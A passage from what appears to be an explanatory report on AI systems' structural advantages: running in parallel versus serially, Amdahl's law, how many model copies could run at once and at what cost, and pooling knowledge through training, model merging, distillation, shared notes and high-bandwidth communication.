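Breadth is easier to increase, because a company can rent more chips and run more copies in parallel. Zhang and colleagues tested how well parallel copies replace a longer sequence of steps. In the serial version, their model wrote a program, checked it, and revised it based on that check, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel version, it wrote up to 16 programs independently and submitted the one that did best in its own checks. Both versions started from a success rate of about 34% with a single attempt on a test set of 456 hard problems.

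With 160,000 tokens per problem, the serial version solved about 49% and the parallel version 45%. The serial version did better at every budget tested, presumably because each round could correct specific errors from the previous one. Parallel attempts can't do that, and the model also has to select the best one. In a separate test with eight attempts per problem, at least one attempt was correct for 54% of the problems, but the model's final choice was correct for only 48%.

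Running attempts in parallel saves time. At 100 tokens a second, one copy needs 83 minutes to write 500,000 tokens, while 16 copies sharing the work need just over five. With a faster model, there is less need to split the work, since one copy running at 750 tokens a second would finish in 11 minutes and could still learn from its mistakes along the way.

The serial version levelled off at about 55% once it had used 500,000 tokens. Running 16 such sequences in parallel raised the result to 61%, but used 7.6 million tokens, about 15 times as many. For the price of ultrafast service, a user could instead buy six times as many tokens at standard speed, and these results suggest that the extra tokens might help the model solve a few more problems. That is probably a better use of the money if nobody is waiting for the answer. But Zhang and colleagues tested only one fairly small model on one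 kind of problem, and the balance may be different for work that is harder to check.

### Amdahl's law

Making a model think faster may not speed up a project by as much. Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol at standard and ultrafast speed on matched tasks. The model generated tokens up to 14 times faster, but it finished legal, financial and engineering tasks only 5.6 times sooner, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam 6.9 times sooner. Agents spend part of their time running tools and waiting for web pages and files, and a faster model doesn't shorten that time.

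Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up:

speedup = 1/((1−f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are other work. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times faster. If only half of the project is thinking, it takes 50.5 days, which is just under twice as fast.

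| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The law can also be used to estimate, from the overall speedup, what share of the original time was spent generating tokens. If tokens were generated the full 14 times faster in the Cerebras comparison, that share must have been about 88% on the professional tasks and 92% on the exam questions. An infinitely fast model would then complete the professional tasks less than nine times as fast as the standard one. A larger speedup would require faster tools as well.

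Sotala applied the same formula to computers with many processors and also cited the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply that, in practice, people with more computing power often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Similarly, if an engineering team must wait ten days for a test, a fast AI system could use the time to compare a thousand designs instead of ten and choose a better one for the next test. The project would take just as long but produce a better result, an improvement the speedup formula doesn't measure.

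Amdahl's law also weakens an old argument for runaway progress. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls it the "speed explosion" and quotes a version Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose human-level AI systems design computer chips, and computing speed doubles after every two years of their work. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physical laws would stop this at some point.

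The explosion fails much earlier if part of each cycle isn't thinking. If manufacturing takes up 10% of the first two-year cycle and faster designers can't speed it up, the cycles take 2 years, 1.1 years, about 8 months and so on, but never less than about ten weeks. Speed doubling every ten weeks would still be extraordinary. If manufacturing takes up half of the first cycle, no later cycle can be shorter than a year.

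The argument also assumes that better chips make each system think faster. Sotala observed in 2012 that computing power was growing mainly through more parallel processing. Because memory limits how fast today's models run, chips that can do more multiplications at once let a company run more copies of a model but do much less to speed up each copy.

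## How many copies of an AI system could work at once?

A company that has just trained a leading AI model could probably run about a million copies of it on the chips it used for training, with each copy writing roughly as fast as a person thinks in words. That figure comes from a short calculation with uncertain inputs, and published estimates range from a few hundred thousand copies to several hundred million. Cost matters too, because an hour of work from the most capable agents can cost more than an hour of an engineer's time.

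### What a copy takes with it

Copying a model's weights copies everything it learned in training. A company can also copy the state of a task in progress. Genewein and colleagues compare a system's code to DNA and its memory state to the experiences of a lifetime. If an agent spends two days learning how a hospital's billing software works, the company can save the agent's context and use it to start fifty copies that already know the software.

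The working data saved for each copy is small. The research group Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), calculates that Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, keeps about 280 MB of it for a context of 8,000 tokens. At the same rate, a context of 128,000 tokens would take about 4.5 GB, roughly the size of a high-definition film. Copies on the same rack of chips share one set of weights, so each extra copy needs memory only for its own context.

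Each person has to learn a skill separately. An American surgeon typically spends four years at college, four at medical school and at least five training in a hospital, and nobody can copy one surgeon's skills to the next. Training a leading model costs far more than training a surgeon, but the developer pays for it only once, however many copies of the model run.

### What copying does to wages

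In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson examined how copying "uploads", or simulated human brains, would affect wages. An upload who is a contract lawyer might agree to make a copy whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy would need no upbringing or training and could start work immediately. If even a few uploads think this way, the supply of contract lawyers grows until pay falls to about the lowest wage any of them will accept. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one mind. Hanson thought this sameness might be a handicap in creative work but an asset in contract law, where standardised workers could more easily build a reputation.

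Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that companies could keep producing digital minds until each one earns only what it costs to make and run. Wages would then fall towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a person to live on. A company could also immediately replace an old mind with a fully formed copy of the newest version, whereas people need nine months to produce a baby, who must then grow up.

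Today's models aren't paid wages, so the price of their work could fall as low as the cost of chips and electricity, but only if chips are plentiful. While chips are scarce, their owners can charge almost as much as the copies' work earns. The wage argument therefore depends on how many copies the available chips can run.

### From training compute to copies

Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of weights the model uses for that token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N operations per token: 2N to make a prediction and another 4N or so to work out how each weight should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. The same amount of compute could instead produce

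6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

The size of a model doesn't affect how many copies of it can run on the chips that trained it. A model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as much computation to train on the same text, but also ten times as much to run.

If a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could produce 90 trillion tokens over the next 100 days. That is about 10 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies that each write 10 tokens a second.

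All three inputs are assumptions. *Counting AGIs*, a forum analysis from November 2024, reports that training runs commonly last 100 days and that no leading model had taken more than 180. Ten tokens a second is slightly faster than human thought, which Epoch AI estimates at about 380 words a minute, or 8 tokens a second. The 30 trillion figure is a round guess, because developers often keep the amount of training text secret.

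| Change to the assumptions | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 1 million |
| 10 trillion training tokens | 350,000 |
| 100 trillion training tokens | 3.5 million |
| Training takes 180 days | 580,000 |
| Each copy writes 100 tokens a second | 100,000 |
| Each copy writes 100 tokens a minute | 6 million |
| Later training stages double the compute, still in 100 days | 2 million |
| Chips are a quarter as efficient at running the model as at training it | 260,000 |

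The last two changes are quite realistic. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have started to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. A developer that needs twice the compute in the same 100 days must have twice as many chips, which can run twice as many copies.

Lower efficiency would reduce the number of copies. The formula counts only arithmetic, but memory often sets the limit, especially with a long context. Epoch AI estimates that when each request contains 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, the same chips produce only a fortieth as much output. A loss of that size would reduce a million copies to 25,000. Agents that store their processed context between steps would lose less, but a million is probably still too high for copies doing long and complicated work, because agents need long contexts.

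### What others have estimated

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made much the same calculation for GPT-4, according to *Counting AGIs*. Davidson assumed about 500 billion weights and 20 training tokens per weight, or 10 trillion tokens in total. Three times that amount in 115 days is 3 million tokens a second, or 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second. Davidson expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, assuming each would train on ten times as much data as the one before.

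Holden Karnofsky gave a much larger estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He argued that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same amount of compute to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He assumed that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations per second, so the training compute could run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is about a thousand times the work of a million copies running for 100 days, which comes to less than 300,000 years.

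The difference comes from the size of the training run. A copy that needs 10^14 operations a second to produce 10 tokens a second has about 5 trillion weights. Training that model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 10^27 operations, a thousandth of what Karnofsky assumed. *Counting AGIs* projects that training runs will reach 10^30 operations in about 2034, so Karnofsky's number is reasonable for a system from the mid-2030s but far too high for the models of 2026.

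Some forecasts estimate both the number of copies and their speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the resources used for training could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use only 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. Their total output would equal that of 50 million copies working at human speed.

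In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* tried to measure work instead of counting copies. It estimated that GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so by this measure GPT-5 would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that took a person an hour, which would make it equal to only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

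That range is too wide to forecast OpenAI's workforce, and the estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do. Comparing the two methods is more informative, because it shows that counting tokens at human thinking speed can exaggerate the amount of work by a factor of 3 to 30. By October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI were arguing that the compute buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

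A company could also run its system on more chips than it used for training. The world's AI chips now have the computing power of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use only a minority of that power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A developer with a profitable enough system could rent more. According to *Counting AGIs*, renting more probably wouldn't add much, since rivals would want the same chips and governments might restrict access to them.

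### What an hour of work costs

A copy that writes 10 tokens a second produces 36,000 tokens an hour, which costs $1.44 at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price of $40 per million output tokens. But if Astra needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did for software work that takes a person an hour, that work costs $4 to $40, plus the cost of input. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. It says $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, which comes to $60 per million output tokens with the input included.

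The most capable agents can cost much more on hard tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord used a 2025 METR chart to estimate what agents cost for each hour a person would need to do the same task. At the task length where each model was cheapest, the cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks.

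An agent working at its 50% time horizon also fails half the time. If a customer can recognise a failure and try again, each success costs on average twice as much as a single attempt, or about $700 an hour for o3. The cost is higher if failed attempts do damage.

Ord found that models capable of longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, which he considered moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising. If so, the first agents able to do a month-long project may be too expensive for most employers. Ord also warned that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and that its estimates could be several times too high. The sample was small and the models are now old, so the exact figures are much less reliable than the general pattern that costs rise near a model's limit.

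This weakens the estimate of a million copies. If an hour of engineering takes 100,000 to a million tokens, a million copies writing 10 tokens a second would do the work of only 36,000 to 360,000 engineers at any one time, though that is still a very large workforce.

### How fast the cost falls

The price of a given AI ability has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for leading models. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a September 2026 study of five benchmarks found a faster fall, by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023.

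Part of this comes from price competition, which can't keep cutting prices at the same rate once profit margins are thin. Genewein and colleagues therefore make a more cautious estimate for the underlying cost of compute. Better hardware cuts the cost by a factor of about 1.5 a year and better algorithms by about 3, for a combined factor of 4.5, which they round down to at least 4. At a factor of 4, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten.

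Most of that fall in cost depends on better algorithms. If algorithms stopped improving and only hardware got cheaper, the billion-dollar workload would still cost $39 million after eight years.

The rising costs that Ord found are compatible with these falling prices, because Ord looked at the hardest tasks each new model can do, while the price studies measured the cost of abilities that models already had. If costs fall fourfold each year, o3's $350 an hour would drop below the engineer's $120 in about nine months. An agent that costs 100 times as much as an engineer would match the engineer's cost in a little over three years. High running costs may therefore delay millions of capable copies by a few years, but they are a weak reason to expect that those copies will never exist.

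Growing demand could make the delay longer. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. If demand grows faster than supply, the price of running a leading model can stay high or rise, even though the same work takes less compute than before.

### Growth in effective compute

Companies are also buying more chips, so the number of possible copies grows faster than the cost per copy falls. Genewein and colleagues combine the main trends into a single growth rate for effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and algorithms need a third of the compute for the same result. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth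 a year.

If effective compute grew tenfold each year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of 10 billion. Companies could then run 10 billion copies of today's models for every copy they can run now, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Genewein and colleagues present this as an extrapolation and warn that the true growth rate could be much higher or lower.

The result depends heavily on the yearly growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives almost the same figure for hardware, 1.49 times a year. It also reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, which already includes improvements in the chips themselves. If 2.5 replaces the first two factors, effective compute grows 7.5 times a year instead of 11.25. However, the compute used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and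 Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year. Together, those figures give growth of 30 times a year.

After a decade, the high estimate is a million times the low one. The growth behind the high estimate is hard to sustain, because training compute has grown partly through longer training runs, and these can't keep getting longer every year. Total spending also can't keep growing by a factor of 2.5 every year, since ten years at that rate would multiply it by about 9,500.

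Effective compute is also an indirect measure of the number of copies, because companies use much of it to train larger models and run experiments, and a better training method doesn't always make the finished model cheaper to run. A more direct measure is the amount of work the world's chips can do when running agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing power had grown only 2.6 times.

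### How many copies run now

Millions of copies already run at once, though most do small, unrelated jobs. By May 2026, Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, according to Epoch AI. If one token in nine was output, Google's models produced about 130 million tokens a second, the equivalent of 13 million copies each producing 10 tokens a second. Many of these tokens probably went into short summaries of search results.

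Existing hardware could support many more copies. Epoch AI calculated that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second when running a model like Kimi K2.6. At 10 tokens a second per copy, this is enough for 50 million copies with long contexts or 2 billion with short ones. Kimi K2.6 is weaker than the best closed models, which may need more compute per token.

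A single company can now use the equivalent of tens of thousands of AI copies at once. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, most of them probably input. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for each output token in this kind of work. At that ratio, the models would have produced about 890,000 output tokens a second. That equals the output of nearly 90,000 copies, each producing about 10 tokens a second day and night, or about one copy for each employee.

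Use is growing fastest among AI researchers. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last, since a year of monthly doubling would multiply the spending by about 4,000. Some of the research already consists of large batches of separate problems. Genewein and colleagues mention one batch in which OpenAI's systems generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs a computer could check.

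## Can AI systems pool what each has learned?

Copying passes on what one AI system already knows. Pooling would also combine what separate copies go on to learn. If a thousand copies each spent a day on a different job, each could finish the day knowing what all the others had learned. Developers get very close to this while training a model. Copies already in use pool much less and rely mostly on written notes, as people do.

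### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that digital hardware lets machines pool knowledge in a way people can't. Thousands of identical copies of a model can run on different computers, train on different data, and then average the changes to their weights. No two brains are wired the same way, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. People have to teach each other instead, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

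Copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their weights, Hinton says in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Zheng and Meister estimate the rate of human behaviour at 10 bits a second, and at that rate a person would need about 3,200 years to pass on as much.

The comparison is unfair to people, because an update includes a change for every weight even when the copy has learned only a few facts. Engineers can discard more than 99% of an update with little harm. A better argument for Hinton's view is that some knowledge is hard to put into words. A radiologist can't write down everything that makes a shadow look suspicious, but a change to a model's weights can carry that kind of skill.

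### Averaging updates during training

Most large models already learn the way Hinton describes. Every copy starts with the same weights. Each processes its own batch of data and calculates how every weight should change to improve its predictions. The computers average these changes and apply the result to all the copies, which are then identical again.

Suppose one of a model's weights is 0.50. One copy of the model processes medical papers and calculates that the weight should rise by 0.03, while another processes computer code and calculates that it should fall by 0.01. The average is a rise of 0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. A single copy that processed both batches before updating the weight would get the same result. Averaging at every step therefore loses nothing, and the thousands of copies in a training run are equivalent to one model that processes thousands of texts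 at once.

However, the copies have to exchange huge amounts of data at every step, which normally requires very fast connections. Google DeepMind has tested a method called DiLoCo that reduces this communication by having groups of chips train separately for a while and then combine their accumulated changes. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided a training run among eight such groups, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. They split the model into 24 fragments and synchronised each fragment once every 24 steps. A central program combined the changes without waiting for any group whose chips had failed.

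In *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a model with 5 billion weights, trained this way on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on a set of language tests, compared with 70.1 for standard training. On image tests it scored 58.8, compared with 58.7 for standard training. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed a connection of 0.84 gigabits per second, while standard training needed 198. The team also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

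Copies that exchange updates less often drift further apart. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares intervals for a small language model trained on two machines. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 34.1 when the machines exchanged updates at every step, 35.4 at every 128 steps, and 36.4 at every 512. The data sent fell from 200,000 gigabytes to 24. With four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging at every step, so the loss in performance from a moderate interval is small and hard to measure.

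The groups of chips don't have to belong to the same company. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet links and let anyone with suitable hardware join. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time, then sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 weights, rounded to two bits each. They kept the unsent remainder and added it to later updates. This made each update more than 146 times smaller, reducing it from about 288 gigabytes to under 2.

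The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse on a test of everyday common sense, scoring 80.6 to LLaMA's 84.3. Meta's model dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the method would work for frontier models. But the result does show that slow links are no longer a serious obstacle to pooling for models of this size.

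Pooling also spreads mistakes, since one participant's bad update would reach everyone. Lidin and colleagues therefore used a validator, a program that applied a sample of the updates and checked whether the model's predictions improved. It penalised participants whose updates helped more on random data than on the data assigned to them, which suggested that they had copied someone else's work. A company that let copies of its model learn from millions of customers would need a similar defence.

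### Merging models that have trained apart

Developers sometimes want to combine models that have already spent weeks learning different skills. Keep the Future Human includes this among AI's structural advantages, saying that networks can merge their knowledge to "transfer whole skillsets". The usual method starts from a shared base model:

θ = θ0 + Σ λi(θi − θ0)

Here θ0 is the list of weights in the base model, θi is the list in specialist i, and θ is the list in the merged model. The difference θi − θ0 is what specialist i's extra training changed, and λi is how strongly that change is added. Researchers had been averaging the weights of related networks since the 1990s, and Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues popularised adding and subtracting these weight changes in 2022 under the name "task arithmetic".

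Suppose a model has only two weights. Training on mathematics changes them by (2, 1), and training on law changes them by (0, −1). Adding both changes in full gives (2, 0). The changes to the second weight cancel, so the merged model loses all of the law change and the smaller part of the mathematics change. Averaging gives (1, 0), which also halves the remaining mathematics change. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) uses the standard term, "interference", for the resulting loss of skill.

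Merging works because models that start from the same base tend to stay in one connected region of good solutions, as *USA* (2026) explains. A point between two of them is therefore often a good solution too. Two models trained from different starting points have no such relation. The same weight may help with grammar in one and with chemistry in the other, so averaging the two values makes no sense.

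Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested 22 merges of specialist models that shared a base model. They looked most closely at a mathematics model and a coding model, both built on Qwen2.5-7B. The scores below are percentages on MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
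|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Coding specialist | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Plain merge | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Repaired merge | 30.2 | 51.2 |

The plain merge was far worse at both subjects than either specialist. To repair it, Lee and colleagues kept only the averaged changes that were large compared with the disagreement between the specialists. This left about 0.1% of the merged weights changed, and the total change was 2.2% as large as in the plain merge. The repaired model was therefore very close to the base model, and scored 67.8 on six general tests, compared with 68.0 for the base. The repair prevented the damage, but much of the specialist skill in mathematics was still missing.

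Lee and colleagues counted 15 of the 22 merges as harmless, meaning that the merged model scored no more than about a point below the base model. A merge could meet this standard without preserving any of the new skills. Some of the 15 did improve on the base model. The largest gain, from 59.3 to 64.5, came from merging a model with a further-trained version of itself, which left few differences to reconcile.

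They could often predict the damage from the weights alone, by measuring how much the specialists' changes differ. In the two-weight example, the average squared size of the changes is 3 and the squared size of their average is 1, so averaging removes two thirds of the squared size. Using a score based on this measure, they correctly predicted the results of 12 of 14 merges before anyone tested them.

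More learning can make a merge worse. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on Japanese text and another on biomedical abstracts. Merging them after a billion tokens each did no harm. Further training at a higher learning rate made each copy better in its own field, but the merged model then scored 20.3 points below the base model. The copies that would gain most from pooling may therefore be the hardest to combine.

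Merging specialist models may work better if developers plan for it when training them. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports that adding changes learned for other tasks to a specialist can substantially impair it. The paper proposes training each specialist so that its predictions on other specialists' tasks match the base model's. A company can do this with its own specialists, but not with models that other people have already trained.

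### Distillation from one model into another

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, so no weights need to be combined. The teacher's probabilities are more informative than its final answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a photograph "dog" but also gives probabilities for a wolf and a turtle. A student that copies all three numbers learns that dogs look more like wolves than like turtles, which it could not learn from the label alone.

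The probabilities of wrong answers are often tiny, so developers enlarge them with a setting called temperature:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

The teacher gives each possible answer a score z, and a higher temperature T spreads probability more evenly across the answers. If dog, wolf and turtle score 5, 2 and −1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. A temperature of 3 gives 67%, 24% and 9%, which makes the similarities between the answers much easier to learn from. Hinton and two colleagues at Google introduced this technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), mainly to transfer a large model's knowledge to a smaller one that needed less computation.

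Hinton later wrote in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) that distillation is less effective than sharing weights but works quite well, and doesn't require the networks' inputs to have the same structure. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) argues mathematically that distilling a trained model can often take much less data and compute than learning from scratch.

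The Chinese company DeepSeek ran a large test in January 2025, described in *DeepSeek-R1*. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated with its R1 model, and trained smaller models on them. R1 has 671 billion weights. A smaller model with 32 billion weights, built on another company's base model, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American school students, compared with R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model on scored problems, without R1's examples, it reached only 47%. The gap between the smaller model and R1 was wider on a set of graduate-level science questions, where they scored 62.1% and 71.5%.

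So a student can keep most of a skill even when its design differs from the teacher's, which isn't possible with merging. A developer could also pool several specialists by training one student on a mixture of their answers. This probably causes less interference than adding up weights, because the student practises all the skills together and training corrects changes that help one skill but damage another. However, this method requires a new training run, and the student learns only what the examples cover, so it won't pick up the teacher's knowledge of tax law if nobody asks the teacher about it.

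### Notes, tools and records

Copies of a model can share lessons without training if one writes them down and the others read them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps such as email and payments. A model attempted a task, reviewed what had gone right or wrong, and added short entries to a shared list of advice for later attempts. Its success rate on the standard tasks rose from 63.7% to about 76%, with no change to its weights.

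How the notes were kept mattered a great deal. When the model rewrote the whole document after each task, one rewrite cut it from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the success rate fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, worse than with no notes. Adding entries one at a time avoided this. Longer notes aren't always better either. Zhang, Ji and colleagues found that agents produced slower programs when they could read everyone's full records.

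A copy can also pass on a tool. If one agent writes a program that converts a hospital's old records correctly, the others can run it without working out the method again. Sotala imagined in 2012 that digital minds would package skills as self-contained modules, until a whole population relied on a few modules and learned very little individually. The closest commercial equivalent is Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. Each skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent opens when a job calls for it. People share manuals and software too, but ten thousand copies can, and will, all read a new manual within seconds of its publication.

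Each new copy has to read the notes again, because it can't use them until they are in its context. At the Claude price of $10 per million tokens, 18,000 tokens of notes cost 18 cents to read. That is cheap for an afternoon's work, but notes on everything a company's agents had learned would not fit in any model's context.

Digital systems can also save complete records of their work and replay them later for training. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could use many lifetimes of such experience to train a specialist quickly, then run as many copies as they need. Citing 2021 work by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, they warn that watching somebody else act can be "causally insufficient" for learning to make decisions.

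Suppose a mechanic listens to each engine, replaces the faulty part, and writes down the repair but not the sound. Because the replaced part was faulty in every record, a model that learns from them may choose a fuel pump more or less at random and then treat its own choice as evidence that the pump was broken. More records of the same kind won't help. The model needs a record of what the mechanic heard, or it needs to try repairs itself and find out which cars still don't start.

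### Learning from work already under way

The most valuable kind of pooling would let copies of a model keep learning while they work and share their improvements. Most companies instead keep a model's weights fixed between releases. One reason is the cost of the extra training. Another is that much ordinary work isn't scored, so it isn't clear what the model should learn from it.

A deeper problem is that models forget old lessons when they learn new ones, because training changes some of the same weights that store the old ones. Learning law after mathematics can therefore do the same damage as merging the two. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) measured this forgetting by teaching new facts to a small language model. Ordinary training cut the model's score on an older set of factual questions by 89%, and a common method that trains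 only a small set of added weights cut it by 71%.

Lin and colleagues then used a model with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned just as much, and its old score fell by only 11%. That is a big improvement, but losing 11% with every new batch of facts would soon become serious. Developers can also mix old material into the new. Lidin and colleagues, for example, used ordinary web text for about a quarter of their final training phase. This works well but requires keeping the old data and paying to process it again. Learning continuously without forgetting is therefore only partly solved.

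Narrow exceptions already exist. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and the company scores each suggestion by whether the programmer accepts or ignores it. In September 2025 Cursor described pooling these scores from all its users and releasing updated weights several times a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted the ones it made 28% more often. Thousands of copies learned from one another's work, but the task was small and the feedback arrived within seconds. An agent that advises on hospital buildings might wait ten years to learn whether its advice was good.

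Hinton's argument accurately describes how models are trained and largely explains why they know so much more than any one person, but it is a poor description of how most of them share experience afterwards. If a copy at one hospital discovers that a supplier's invoices list the wrong dates, it can tell every other copy by the afternoon, because the discovery fits in a sentence. But if the copy slowly improves at judging which patients are about to get worse, and can't say how, the others will probably have to wait for the next round of training to gain that skill.

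## How fast can AI systems communicate, and how well do they work in teams?

Running copies of an AI model share what they learn mainly in writing, so the benefit depends on how fast they can exchange messages and how well they use them. A model writes about 30 times as fast as a person speaks, and models that exchanged their internal states directly could send thousands of times more data per token. In experiments, the gains from doing so have been much smaller than the increase in data, and teams of AI agents waste time in many of the same ways as teams of people.

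### Speech, text and internal states

Speech carries about 35 to 40 bits of information a second across languages, according to *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain prepares words for speaking. The figure usually given is 39. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Speakers average about six syllables a second, but they talk faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so the information rate stays about the same.

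A language model that picks each token from a list of 100,000 can send at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits per token. At 100 tokens a second, that is 1,660 bits a second, or 43 times the figure for speech. Real text carries much less because readers can guess much of it, such as the word after "the United States of". If a reader's average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens, each token carries two bits and the rate falls to 200 bits a second. But listeners can also guess some of what they hear, so it is fairer to compare how quickly a model and a speaker convey the same words, and by that measure the model is 30 times faster.

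The difference in reading speed is larger, since a model can read whole books in seconds. A thousand copies can also read the same report at once. Genewein and colleagues expect this to change how organisations work. Human managers can listen to only a few people, so large organisations need layers of managers who summarise for the layer above. An AI manager could hear from everyone directly. If 1,000 agents each sent a 1,000-token report, the reports would exactly fill a one-million-token context. A human manager would need about 50 hours to read them.

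A model's internal states could carry far more information than text. For each token, every layer of the model calculates a list of numbers. A list of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits, about 7,900 times the maximum for a text token. A model also stores numbers from its layers for every token in its context, in what is called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. Kimi K2.6's KV cache takes up about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, or 280,000 bits per token.

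Text leaves out information that could be useful, such as how uncertain a model is. A model that gives "Tuesday" a probability of 55% and "Thursday" 45% may write "Tuesday", and the reader sees no sign of doubt even though the model's internal state still contains both possibilities.

### Why capacity is not the same as useful information

Suppose one copy of a model reads a 1,000-token contract and sends its KV cache to another copy. At Kimi's rate, the cache takes up 280 million bits, while the contract contains at most 16,600 bits. But the second copy has the same weights, so it could calculate the whole cache from the contract. Sending the cache saves it the work of reading the contract, but gives it no information beyond what is in the contract.

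A cache can be more useful when the sender has already reasoned about the contract, because repeating that reasoning would take the receiver much longer than reading the contract. Even then, the receiver has to be able to use the numbers in the cache, and a two-line summary may give it most of the benefit.

### Experiments with internal states

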